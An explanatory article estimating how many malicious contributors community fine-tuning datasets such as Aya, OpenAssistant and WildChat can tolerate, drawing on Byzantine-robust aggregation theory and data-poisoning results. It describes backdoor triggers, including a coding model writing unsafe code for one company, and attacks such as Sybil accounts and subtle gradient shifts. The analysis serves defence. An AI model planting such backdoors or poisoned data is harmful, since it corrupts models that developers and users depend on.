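# How many malicious contributors a community-built fine-tuning dataset can tolerate

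## How community fine-tuning datasets are built and attacked

A community fine-tuning dataset is a collection of example prompts and answers that developers use to train a language model. Volunteers write or rate the examples, and the organisers cannot vet most of these contributors. Volunteers build these datasets because companies tend to keep their own training examples private and because there is little commercial data in most of the world's languages. Joining is usually easy, and some contributors may want the finished model to misbehave, so the organisers need to know how many malicious contributors they can tolerate before the model is compromised.

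Two bodies of research help estimate how many malicious contributors a dataset can tolerate. Research on Byzantine-robust learning proves what a training procedure can guarantee when some fraction of the participants send it false information. In the other body of research, researchers plant bad examples in training data and measure how the trained model behaves. The theorems concern fractions of participants and the experiments mostly concern numbers of examples, so both kinds of results must be converted into a number of contributors.

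### What one example does to a model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a passage fluently but is unreliable at doing what a user asks. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it again, far more briefly, on examples of the behaviour they want. Most of these examples are instruction-answer pairs. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) includes one in which the instruction asks in Portuguese for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia, and the answer names Salvador and adds some history.

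For each pair, the training software computes a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. With x for the prompt, y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer and θ for the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), the loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. A small step against the gradient makes that answer more probable, so the gradient fixes the direction in which the example pushes the model. In practice the software takes a batch of B examples, averages their gradients g₁, …, g_B and moves the parameters by a small multiple η of the average:

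θ ← θ − η · (g₁ + … + g_B)/B.

Every example in the batch has the same weight in the average, including poisoned examples, which people submit to change the model's behaviour in a way the organisers do not want. The effects of examples that push the model in the same direction add up over training, while conflicting effects partly cancel, so it matters a good deal whether honest examples cover the same kinds of input as the poisoned ones.

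Developers can use contributors' ratings to train a separate reward model that predicts which of several answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. More simply, they can fine-tune the language model on the answers that raters ranked highest. Either way, a malicious contributor can influence the model by submitting only ratings.

### OpenAssistant and Aya

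OpenAssistant was an attempt to make an open equivalent of the human-written examples used to train ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) reports more than 13,500 volunteers, 152,867 human-written messages in 35 languages, and 461,292 quality ratings. The conversations form trees, with an opening prompt at the root and alternative replies branching from it. A web application split the work into single steps, such as writing a prompt, replying to someone else's, or ranking a set of replies.

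Under this arrangement, a saboteur would probably have had a better chance of reaching a model with a bad reply inside a growing tree than with a bad opening prompt, provided other volunteers let the reply through. Volunteers wrote so many opening prompts that the project chose by lottery which ones to develop, and at release 52,159 of the 66,497 trees were still a single prompt waiting in the lottery. For most fine-tuning, Kilcher and colleagues recommend the completed trees, which hold 92,365 messages. Volunteers' rankings also mattered, because the project trained one of its models only on the top-ranked conversation threads.

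Aya aimed to collect instruction-answer pairs from fluent speakers of languages that earlier datasets had neglected. It had 2,997 registered users, who signed in through Discord or Google, and the finished dataset holds 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Of these, 138,844 were new, and the rest were edited versions of existing pairs. About two-thirds of the edits were to pairs that Aya's own contributors had written. A malicious contributor could therefore have altered existing pairs as well as submitting new ones.

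Simple division gives about 11 messages per OpenAssistant volunteer and 68 pairs per registered Aya user, but contributions were uneven. In OpenAssistant, a small number of heavy users supplied a significant share of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have automated their entries. Aya set no quota. One of its users made 3,684 contributions, in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, that were not phrased as instructions but used an extract of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. That is 54 times the average and equal to 1.8% of the size of the finished dataset. Singh and colleagues cite the case to explain why they needed a systematic way to check quality. Nothing suggests malice, but the case shows how much a single account could submit.

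The skew was even greater within languages. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages the five most active people wrote all the data, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did. A single malicious volunteer, just 0.03% of Aya's registered users, could therefore have written all of its Zulu data.

### How newer datasets admit contributors

OpenAssistant and Aya asked volunteers to write examples, but many newer collections gather conversations that people are having anyway, which changes how much of each example an attacker controls. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) separates two channels. Under direct submission, contributors submit finished examples and can write both the prompt and the answer. Under hosted interaction, a provider runs a chatbot and keeps the conversations, so contributors control the prompts while the provider's model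 writes the answers. Hosted interaction gives attackers less control, but they can still prompt the model to produce roughly the text they want.

The French government's compar:IA is a hosted site where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a deliberately low barrier to entry, with a consent box to tick but no account to create. The site keeps no identifiers beyond short-term session numbers. It had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. The consolidated release of July 2026, which *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses, contains 641,277 conversation turns and roughly 208,000 reactions. This openness suits a service that schools and universities use heavily, but nobody could tell one person voting five hundred times from five hundred people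 using the session numbers alone. The votes are more exposed than the rest of the data because the visitor controls them completely.

WildChat, another hosted collection, offered free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to publish the transcripts. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined a version with 4.74 million conversations from 2.64 million users, nearly 95% of whom had held just one. Only 837 users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of these had produced 125,495 conversations, or 2.6% of the dataset; if the sample is typical, all 837 produced around 7%. These figures are uncertain because WildChat records hashed internet addresses and no names, so a "user" may not be one person.

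Some people contribute to a dataset without signing up. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes how researchers assembled ShareChat, a 2025 dataset, by searching a web archive for links to conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. In principle, anyone who posts a conversation where an archive will find it could contribute to the next such dataset.

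Agent traces, a newer kind of material, are logs of sessions in which a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) works on somebody's software. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects traces from public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers opt in by installing a logging tool from the company Entire.io, and an automatic pipeline then finds their repositories and downloads the logs. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, up from 205 repositories in April. Around 16% of the sessions come from one repository belonging to Entire.io. Researchers have so far used SWE-chat mainly to study and test agents, although Baumann and colleagues also propose using it to train simulated users.

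Other projects ask developers to donate their traces. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) announced in April that users of the company's dataset-hosting site could upload session files unmodified. *DataClaw*, by the developer peteromallet, is a tool for publishing sessions to one's own Hugging Face account under a common tag. It has no central review, so whoever combines the tagged repositories into a training set has to decide whom to trust. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* invites donations without an account, and anonymously if the donor prefers, but a maintainer reviews each one before publication.

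The automatic checks in these tools look for passwords, personal names and other private material. They are a sensible protection for donors but do little to stop an attacker, whose trace need not contain any of these. In *Agent Traces*, Hugging Face likewise asks users to review and redact their traces for privacy. A trace is a text file on the donor's machine, so the donor can edit even the half that a model wrote before sending it. For security purposes, donated traces should therefore be grouped with direct submissions.

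### Two aims and three ways of counting

An attacker who gets examples into one of these collections may want either broad degradation or a backdoor. Broad degradation makes the model worse on ordinary inputs, for example by making its answers less accurate or causing it to refuse reasonable requests. Testers measure it as a fall in scores on ordinary tasks. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might write unsafe code only for users whose files mention a certain company. Testers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour.

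Honest data should protect against degraded answers more than against backdoors. To degrade ordinary answers, poisoned examples have to outweigh honest ones that train the opposite behaviour, so more honest data should make this harder. Honest contributors will hardly ever use a backdoor's trigger, so their data does almost nothing to counteract it. Degradation should therefore depend on the poisoned share of the dataset, and a backdoor more on the absolute number of poisoned examples. Ordinary testing can expose degraded answers, but it can miss a backdoor if no test includes the trigger.

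"How many attackers?" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to accounts, people or examples. Organisers can count examples exactly. If a project requires registration, they can also count contributors, meaning accounts that submit or rate examples. People are much harder to count, because one person can act through many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A limit on examples per account would have stopped the contributor who submitted the most misformatted examples to Aya, who had no reason to evade it, but someone willing to register again could have got around it.

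An organiser needs to know how many malicious people it takes to degrade the model broadly, and how many it takes to plant a backdoor. Both numbers depend on how many poisoned examples the attack requires and how many one person can get accepted across all their accounts.

Theorists start with the worst attacker they can define. A Byzantine contributor can send anything, knows the defence and colludes with other attackers. The name comes from a puzzle in which the generals of a Byzantine army, some of them traitors, must agree on a plan by messenger. Because the definition puts no limit on behaviour, it also covers honest mistakes. A guarantee that holds against one Byzantine contributor would therefore also hold against 3,684 well-meant contributions in the wrong format from a single account.

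Such guarantees depend on how the organiser combines what the contributors send. Suppose ten contributors each report a number, and the nine honest reports lie between 9 and 11. If the organiser takes the mean, the tenth contributor can drag the result to a million by reporting about ten million. The median stays between 9 and 11 whatever the tenth reports, and it stays within the honest range as long as fewer than half the contributors lie. Robust aggregation means combining contributions with a rule, such as the median, whose result a minority cannot move without limit. The breakdown point is the fraction of malicious contributors at which the error can no longer be guaranteed to stay bounded. It is one half for the median and effectively zero for the mean, because a single liar can move the mean by any amount. Below the breakdown point the error is bounded, but the bound may be too large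 to be of much use.

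## The fraction of malicious contributors that breaks robust aggregation

Most theorems about Byzantine contributors concern distributed training, in which contributors keep their examples on their own machines and send gradients to a central server. Suppose f of the n contributors are Byzantine and the server cannot identify them. In each round, the server sends everyone the current model θ. An honest contributor i sends back the gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the average loss on their own examples. A Byzantine contributor can send back any vector of the same dimension. The server combines the n vectors into a single vector R and uses R in place of the batch average to update the model. Someone who can only submit examples has less freedom, so the theorems may overstate what a malicious contributor to a community dataset can do.

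If the aggregation rule R is the plain average of n contributors' gradients, one Byzantine contributor can set the result to any vector v by sending n·v minus the sum of the other gradients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that no linear combination of the gradients withstands even one Byzantine contributor, so giving contributors different weights does not help.

### Four robust aggregation rules

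To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of all the contributors' gradient entries for each parameter. To compute the trimmed mean, it discards the f largest and f smallest entries for each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f.

To compute the geometric median, the server finds the point z with the smallest total distance to all the gradients gᵢ, Σᵢ‖z − gᵢ‖. Each gradient pulls on z with equal force, however far away it is, so an attacker gains almost nothing by sending a very large one.

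Under Krum, the server adds up the squared distances from each contributor's gradient to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the gradient with the lowest total. An attacker's gradient can be selected only if it lies close to many others, most of which should be honest. The rule requires n to be at least 2f + 3, as Malkani notes in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026). Engineers often prefer MultiKrum, a variant that averages several gradients with low totals. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

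A model with a single parameter shows how the rules differ. Seven honest contributors send the values 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, whose mean is 1.0, and three malicious ones send 100. The mean of all ten is 30.7. The median is 1.15, halfway between the two middle values, 1.1 and 1.2. The trimmed mean with f = 3 averages 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which is also 1.15. With one parameter, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. Krum scores each value by its total squared distance to the five nearest other values. The values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.19, while each value of 100 scores above 29,000.

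The attackers still moved the median and the trimmed mean by 0.15, and they could have done so without sending a value as conspicuous as 100. If all three had sent 1.3, a value that an honest contributor also sent, the median and trimmed mean would again be 1.15, and Krum would return 1.2 or 1.3. The plain mean would be only 1.09, so a robust rule can do worse than averaging against attackers who send plausible values.

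An attack called "a little is enough" exploits this by shifting each entry slightly, within the natural spread of the honest values. Malkani tested a version with a shift of one standard deviation on a heart-disease model that four hospitals trained together. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 0.3 points under plain averaging and by 9.5 points under the median.

Theorists summarise how well a rule resists attackers with a robustness coefficient, κ. A rule has coefficient κ if, for every set S of n − f contributors,

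‖R − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the gradients in S from ḡ_S),

where ḡ_S is the mean gradient of that set. The inequality has to hold for every such set because any of them might be the honest one. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). In the example this minimum is 3/4 and the honest values have a variance of 0.04, so even the best possible guarantee would allow an error of √(0.75 × 0.04), or about 0.17. The actual error of 0.15 was close to that. The guarantee is relative to the honest spread: if the honest values had been ten times as far apart, the attackers could have moved the result ten times as far.

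### Why no rule survives at one half

No aggregation rule can bound the error when half the contributors are malicious. Suppose 500 of 1,000 contributors send 0 and the other 500 send 100. Either group could be the honest one, and the server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its output must be at least 50 away from the honest value in one of them. Attackers can make this error arbitrarily large by sending a larger number than 100. The argument fails with 499 attackers, because any 501 contributors who agree must include an honest one.

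The original Krum falls just short of this limit because it requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most 498 attackers in 1,000. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change that raises the maximum to 499.

The limit is half of the contributors only if each has an equal say. Many projects would rather give more weight to people who supply more data, and then the limit becomes half of the total weight. Malkani tested this on skin-lesion images from six medical centres, one of which held 53.4% of the training images. Under a weighted median, that centre's gradient became the result, so the other five had practically no influence. With the weighted median, an attack by the large centre reduced accuracy by 25.1 points more than the loss of its honest data would explain, compared with 3.8 points with the unweighted median.

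### How honest disagreement lowers the limit

The argument for one half assumes that honest contributors roughly agree. When they do not, attackers can hide among them, and the limit falls. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out by how much. They describe heterogeneity, meaning how much honest contributors' data differ, with two numbers, G and B (this B has nothing to do with the batch size). Let H be the set of honest contributors and L_H the average of their losses. Their data satisfy (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every possible model θ,

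(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L_H(θ)‖².

The left-hand side is the spread of the honest gradients around their mean. At the model that suits the honest group best overall, the mean gradient is zero, so G² must be at least as large as the spread that remains there. G is therefore large when contributors want different final models. B allows the spread to grow when the model is far from that point and the mean gradient is large.

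Earlier theorists mostly set B to zero, but Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even for simple regression. In their example, one of two honest contributors has the gradient θ and the other has the gradient 0. The mean gradient is θ/2 and the spread is θ²/4, which no constant G² can bound because θ can be arbitrarily large. The square of the mean gradient is also θ²/4, so B = 1 and G = 0 fit exactly. The gradients differ because one contributor has no data that bear on θ, not because the two disagree.

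More generally, if a share p of the honest contributors all send the same gradient v and the rest send zero, the mean is pv and the spread is p(1 − p)‖v‖², so B² = (1 − p)/p. B is 1 if half of the honest contributors send v, 2 if a fifth do, and 3 if a tenth do. B is therefore high when only a small share of honest contributors have data that teaches the model something it still has to learn.

Allouah and colleagues call a training method resilient if it always produces a model whose honest loss L_H is within some finite ε of the minimum. They consider losses shaped like a smooth bowl, with a curvature of at least μ in every direction. For these, they prove that a method can be resilient only if

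f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f·G²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

For 1,000 contributors the first condition gives these limits:

| B | Limit on f/n | Largest tolerable f | Share of honest contributors supplying the whole pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 499 | all |
| 1 | 1/3 | 333 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 166 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/11 | 90 | 1/10 |

The second condition sets a minimum error that applies even below the limit. At B = 1, the factor f/(n − 3f) is 0.01 with 10 attackers, 0.14 with 100, 0.5 with 200 and 3 with 300. Going from 100 to 154 attackers doubles it. If honest contributors want different final models (G > 0), even one attacker can do some harm. An organiser who cares about quality would have to keep the number of attackers well below 333.

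Both conditions concern the loss on honest data, so they cover broad degradation but not backdoors, which a model with a tiny ε could still have.

### Two situations that the server cannot tell apart

The proof extends the argument for one half by adding people who hardly care about the outcome. Allouah and colleagues divide the contributors into three groups:

- f contributors have the loss (α/2)‖θ − z‖², so they want the model to be at the point z.
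- Another f have the loss (α/2)‖θ‖² and want the model at 0 just as strongly.
- The remaining n − 2f have the loss (1/2K)‖θ‖². They also prefer 0, but when K is large their loss is nearly flat and their gradients are tiny.

Suppose the contributors who want 0 are malicious. The honest contributors are then those who want z and those who are nearly indifferent, and the best model for them is close to z. If the contributors who want z are malicious instead, the best model for the honest ones is exactly 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so it has to produce the same model. In at least one case, the distance between that model and the best one is therefore at least about half the distance from 0 to z.

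The error therefore depends on how far apart 0 and z can be. G limits this distance, but the limit loosens as K grows, and Allouah and colleagues let ‖z‖² grow in proportion to K. Only B can limit K. As K increases, the indifferent group's gradients vanish, so the whole gradient comes from f of the n − f honest contributors. Putting p = f/(n − f) into the formula above gives B² = (n − 2f)/f. If B² can be at least this large, K and the error can grow without limit. Rearranging B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f gives the stated limit, f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). With fewer attackers, K has a maximum, and a K close to it gives the lower bound on the error.

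At B = 1, a project with 999 contributors would fail if 333 wanted z, 333 wanted 0 and 333 hardly cared. It would fail because the attackers are as numerous as the honest contributors whose data bear on the question, however many others there are.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that some set of honest losses with the given B will make any method fail, but a particular dataset with the same B may well tolerate more attackers.

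### What the known rules achieve

A practical rule might not reach this limit. Allouah and colleagues also analyse ordinary gradient descent with a robust rule in place of the average. By the definition of κ, the squared error in each step is at most κG² + κB²‖∇L_H(θ)‖². The steps still make progress as long as the part of the error that grows with the gradient is smaller than the gradient itself, which requires κB² < 1. The squared gradient then settles at or below κG²/(1 − κB²). A rule with the smallest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), would satisfy κB² < 1 exactly when f/n < 1/(2 + B²), which matches the limit on what is possible.

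Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with quite that coefficient. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) comes closer with a Huber rule, in which the server shortens gradients that lie far from the centre before averaging them. For 100 attackers among 1,000 contributors, the table compares the Huber rule's guarantee with the one the same paper lists for the geometric median and the one *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives for a slightly adapted Krum.

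| Rule | Proven κ | κ at f = 100 | B must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 | 2.8 |
| Huber | 2f/(n − 3f) | 0.29 | 1.9 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.1 | 0.44 |
| Krum (adapted) | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.75 | 0.38 |

The condition κB² < 1 also guarantees that the Huber rule tolerates up to 199 attackers in 1,000 at B = 1, 90 at B = 2 and 47 at B = 3, which is 52% to 60% of the theoretical limits. The geometric median and Krum have much weaker guarantees because their coefficients stay large even when there are few attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* addresses this with nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server first replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, reducing κ to the order of f/n.

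A better analysis of the same rules would not remove the error. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that for any κ there is a rule with that coefficient, and a training problem, for which the squared gradient stays at the order of κG²/(1 − κB²). A rule's κ alone therefore cannot guarantee a better bound. They also study the practical case where contributors compute gradients on small random batches. Variation between batches adds to the spread among honest gradients and lets attackers cause more error. Contributors can remove this extra error by sending a running average of their recent gradients, but the error from real differences between their data remains.

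### Experiments on small models

Allouah and colleagues tested their theory on models far smaller than a language model. The first was a linear regression with seven honest contributors and three Byzantine ones. Each honest contributor held a single, distinct data point, so the data were about as heterogeneous as possible. The attackers tried four strategies, including reversing the sign of their gradients and copying an honest contributor. With nearest-neighbour mixing and a trimmed mean, training succeeded against all four, though the attacks slowed it. Earlier theory could not explain this success because it assumed that B = 0, which is false for this regression. The new limit allows three attackers in ten only if B is below 1.15. The result does not show that B was that low, because the four attacks are not the worst case and training could succeed against them even with a higher B.

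In a second experiment, robust rules failed well before attackers made up half of the participants. Ten honest contributors trained a classifier of handwritten digits, each holding images of only one digit. Between one and nine attackers also took part, reversing the sign of their own gradients. The trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and Krum all failed to converge once attackers exceeded a quarter of the participants, even with nearest-neighbour mixing. If the theoretical limit were exactly a quarter, B would be about 1.4.

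In a third experiment, with 20 honest contributors and up to 19 attackers, Allouah and colleagues compared a regression model's final error with the maximum error their theory allows. The two curves had similar shapes, but when attackers made up more than a quarter of contributors, that maximum was larger than the model's error before any training, so the guarantee was useless. They think the proof is too pessimistic by a constant factor.

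Ruan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on handwritten digits and small photographs with 17 participants, four of them malicious. Averaging recent gradients helped against every attack they tried, but the resulting models never performed as well as a model trained with the honest participants alone.

### What B might be for instruction data

Nobody appears to have measured B for a community instruction dataset, but a rough calculation shows how much the limit depends on it. Suppose contributors fall into 65 equally large language groups, as many as Aya has languages, and everyone within a group sends the same gradient. Suppose also that all the gradients are equally long and any two groups' gradients have a cosine similarity of c (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). With G = 0, B² has to be at least 64(1 − c)/(1 + 64c). The limit is then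 34% if c is 0.5 (B is about 1), 10% if c is 0.1 (B is 2.8) and 1.5% if c is 0 (B is 8). For a project with Aya's 2,997 registered users, the tolerable number of attackers would range from 1,009 down to 45. Differences between contributors within a language, such as style, subject or length, would lower these numbers.

It is hard to guess how similar the groups really are. The model learns some of the same things from examples in every language, such as answering the question and then stopping, so the gradients should align early in fine-tuning. Once it has learned these, what it still has to learn is more specific to each language or subject, and B could rise.

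Published work on language models supports the idea that gradients conflict but does not give a value for B. *GradientSpace* (2025) clusters instruction examples by the similarity of their gradients and trains a separate component on each cluster to reduce gradient conflict. *Mitigating Non-IID Drift in Zeroth-Order Federated LLM Fine-Tuning with Transferable Sparsity* (2025) reports that during local training, gradients shrank towards zero for participants whose data were extremely unlike the overall mix, but kept fluctuating for participants with typical data. Gradients that vanish for some participants and not for others make B large. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) assumes a constant bound on how far participants' gradients differ, which amounts to setting B to zero.

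Theory does not give a value of B for language models either. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² need not exceed 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the steepest curvature of any honest contributor's loss and μ can be taken as the gentlest curvature of the average loss. If the ratio between the two were 100, B² could be as high as 199, which would put the limit at 0.5%. But this is only an upper bound on B, and it does not cover language models, whose losses are not convex.

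*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. In regression, B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each contributor uses per round. With enough examples, the limit returns towards one half, and real disagreement between honest contributors appears only in G. Community datasets fit two of the result's conditions badly. The first is that honest contributors' inputs are statistically alike, but a Zulu speaker and a Portuguese speaker write very different prompts. In the two-person example above, B was 1 precisely because the two people had different inputs. The second is that each contributor supplies enough examples, and for nonlinear models the number needed grows with the number of parameters. Language models have billions of parameters, while the average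 Aya user supplied 68 pairs.

An organiser could try to measure B directly, as Allouah and colleagues did when they estimated G and B for their digit classifier. They computed every honest contributor's gradient at 101 models on a straight line between a distant starting point and the trained model, then chose the G and B that fitted those gradients and gave the smallest error bound. However, they considered only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, the range in which f attackers are tolerable. An organiser could therefore use this method to compare error bounds, but not to detect that a project has too many attackers.

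A measurement on instruction data would need to drop that cap and use models that fine-tuning passes through. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) makes part of this easier, because its analysis needs a bound on the differences between honest gradients only at the starting model, which for fine-tuning is the pretrained model the organiser already has. The organiser would still have to compute the gradients from data that may include attackers' examples. An attacker could send ordinary-looking examples during the measurement, or strange ones to make honest contributors seem more varied than they are.

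### The cost to honest minorities

A server cannot tell an attacker from an honest person with unusual data, so robust rules reduce the influence of both. Suppose 100 contributors are all honest and ten of them write in Zulu. For a parameter that matters only for Zulu, those ten send 1 and the other 90 send 0. The plain mean is 0.1, so the model slowly learns. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if the server trims ten values from each end to guard against ten attackers. The geometric median and Krum also give 0 if the contributors differ only on this parameter. The model then learns nothing about Zulu from that parameter. This is the case in which a tenth of the honest contributors account for the whole average, with B = 3 and a limit of nine attackers in 100.

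Few parameters in a real model serve only one language, so the effect should usually be milder. Malkani measured it in medical data with no attackers, comparing each hospital's influence under a robust rule with its normal share. In the heart-disease model, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the patients sent the most unusual gradients. The unweighted robust rules gave that hospital between 49% and 66% of its normal influence.

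Robust aggregation penalises unusual data, which do not always come from small groups. For the skin-lesion images, the largest centre was the most unusual, and the median cut its influence to 48% of normal. Accuracy across all centres fell from 49.6% with plain averaging to 44.3% with the median, again without an attacker. The loss depended heavily on the choice of rule, since accuracy was 49.4% with centred clipping, which Gaucher and colleagues treat as a form of the Huber rule.

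The loss of accuracy also depends on how many attackers the organiser prepares for, since the true number is unknown. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a rule that is robust against a given number of attackers is also robust against any smaller number. But preparing for more attackers raises the smallest possible κ. For 1,000 contributors, it is 0.125 if the organiser prepares for 100 attackers and 0.75 for 300. Ruan and colleagues point out that this lowers accuracy even when everyone is honest.

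For some datasets, discarding unusual contributions is also hard to justify in principle. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) give the example of hate-speech moderation, where honest people disagree about which words are abusive. They argue that removing outliers there can mean ignoring minority views, and that an attacker can always claim to hold one. Ratings of model answers have the same problem whenever people's preferences differ.

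In a multilingual project, a minority can be as small as the 15 annotators of Aya's median language. If a server trimmed the 15 highest and 15 lowest values for each parameter across all 2,997 registered users, it would guard against attackers who made up only 0.5% of contributors. It could still remove everything those 15 annotators contributed to a parameter that only their language uses.

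## What changes when contributors submit data instead of gradients

Contributors to a project like OpenAssistant or Aya send text rather than gradients, and the organiser computes the gradients later. This takes some freedom away from attackers, because every gradient must come from an actual example, which the attacker usually has to write before training starts. The organiser must also decide whether to merge all the examples into one file and ignore who wrote them, or keep track of each contributor's examples during training.

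### What training on a merged file can guarantee

Suppose attackers have corrupted a fraction α of the examples in a merged file. Two classic results limit how low an error rate any training method can guarantee, however large the file is. Both concern yes-or-no questions that a model could learn to answer perfectly from honest data. Kearns and Li (1993) assumed that an attacker gets to replace each example with probability α, and showed that no method can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α), which is 5.3% when α is 5%. Bshouty and colleagues (2002) assumed a stronger attacker, who reads the whole file before choosing which examples to replace, and showed that the limit is then 2α, or 10% for the same α. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) uses both limits as benchmarks.

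For example, suppose a file has 2,000 examples, and 5.3% of honest examples ask the same question and answer "yes". An attacker replaces 100 examples at random, leaving 1,900 honest ones, about 100 of which ask this question. If the attacker's 100 examples all ask it too and answer "no", the two answers are tied. The file would look the same if honest contributors had answered "no" and the attacker "yes". Any method has to pick one answer, and in one of the two cases it will get 5.3% of honest queries wrong. An attacker who can choose which examples to replace can create a tie on a more common question. If 200 of the 2,000 examples ask it, changing the answer in 100 of them creates a tie and raises the error rate to 10%.

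Most contributors can add examples but not delete other people's, so they resemble Kearns and Li's attacker more closely. A project that lets people edit each other's examples, as Aya did, moves towards the 2α limit if the edited version replaces the original.

In both cases the model fails completely on one question and is right about everything else. An attacker with a narrower aim needs far fewer examples. If only 0.1% of honest examples cover a subject, corrupting about 0.1% of the file is enough to match the number of honest examples on that subject.

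### Keeping each contributor's examples together

The outlook is better if the organiser records who wrote each example. Konstantinov and colleagues consider N sources that supply m examples each. Attackers control a fraction α of the sources and can fill them with anything, and the other k = (1 − α)N sources are honest. As long as α is below one half, there is a learner (a training method) whose expected loss, with high probability, exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

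2s(km) + 6α·s(m).

The function s(m) measures sampling error, the largest gap, over all models the learner might choose, between a model's average loss on m honest examples and its true expected loss. Since s(m) shrinks to zero as m grows, the attackers' influence would disappear if each contributor supplied enough examples, but it cannot disappear when the data is merged into one file.

The learner works in three steps:

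1. For each pair of sources, it finds the model whose average loss differs most between them, and treats that difference as the distance between the two sources.
2. It keeps a source if at least half of the other sources lie within a set distance of it.
3. It merges the sources it has kept and trains on them in the usual way.

For every model, an honest source's average loss is within s(m) of the true value, so two honest sources are at most 2s(m) apart. If the learner uses 2s(m) as its cut-off, it keeps all the honest sources. It keeps a malicious source only if that source is within 2s(m) of at least one honest source, and therefore within 3s(m) of the true value. Malicious sources make up at most a fraction α of the sources kept, so they can shift any model's average loss by at most 3α·s(m). They can make the model the learner picks look better than it is and the best model look worse,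 and these two errors add up to the 6α·s(m) in the bound. The learner does not need to know α, whereas a trimmed mean needs an estimate of the number of attackers.

For many kinds of model, s(m) is roughly proportional to 1/√m. In the table, the constant is 1 and α is 5%. The table starts from 1,000 contributors with 68 examples each, the average in Aya.

| Contributors | Examples each | 2/√(km) | 6α/√m | Bound on excess loss |
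|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| 4,000 | 68 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 272 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.022 |

Quadrupling the number of contributors lowers the bound by about 9%, whereas collecting the same number of extra examples from the original contributors halves it. Extra contributors help little because 5% of them are malicious too, and the learner still has only 68 examples to judge each one by. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this entirely. For any learner, there is a task on which the error exceeds α/(8m) with a probability of more than 1/20, however many sources there are. Recruiting more people helps more if the newcomers are honest, because α then falls.

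When each contributor supplies a single example, knowing who wrote it adds nothing, and the problem is the same as with a merged file. WildChat is close to this extreme, since nearly 95% of its users held just one conversation. compar:IA could not use the method, because it keeps no lasting identifiers. A cap on contributions limits how much of the dataset one account can fill, but it has a drawback here too, because it also limits m.

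For learning to be possible, the organiser needs a record of who wrote what, even when attackers are confined to their own accounts. Konstantinov and colleagues show that if the organiser merges the data without this record, attackers who control a fixed set of accounts can still, on some task, cause an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1/20.

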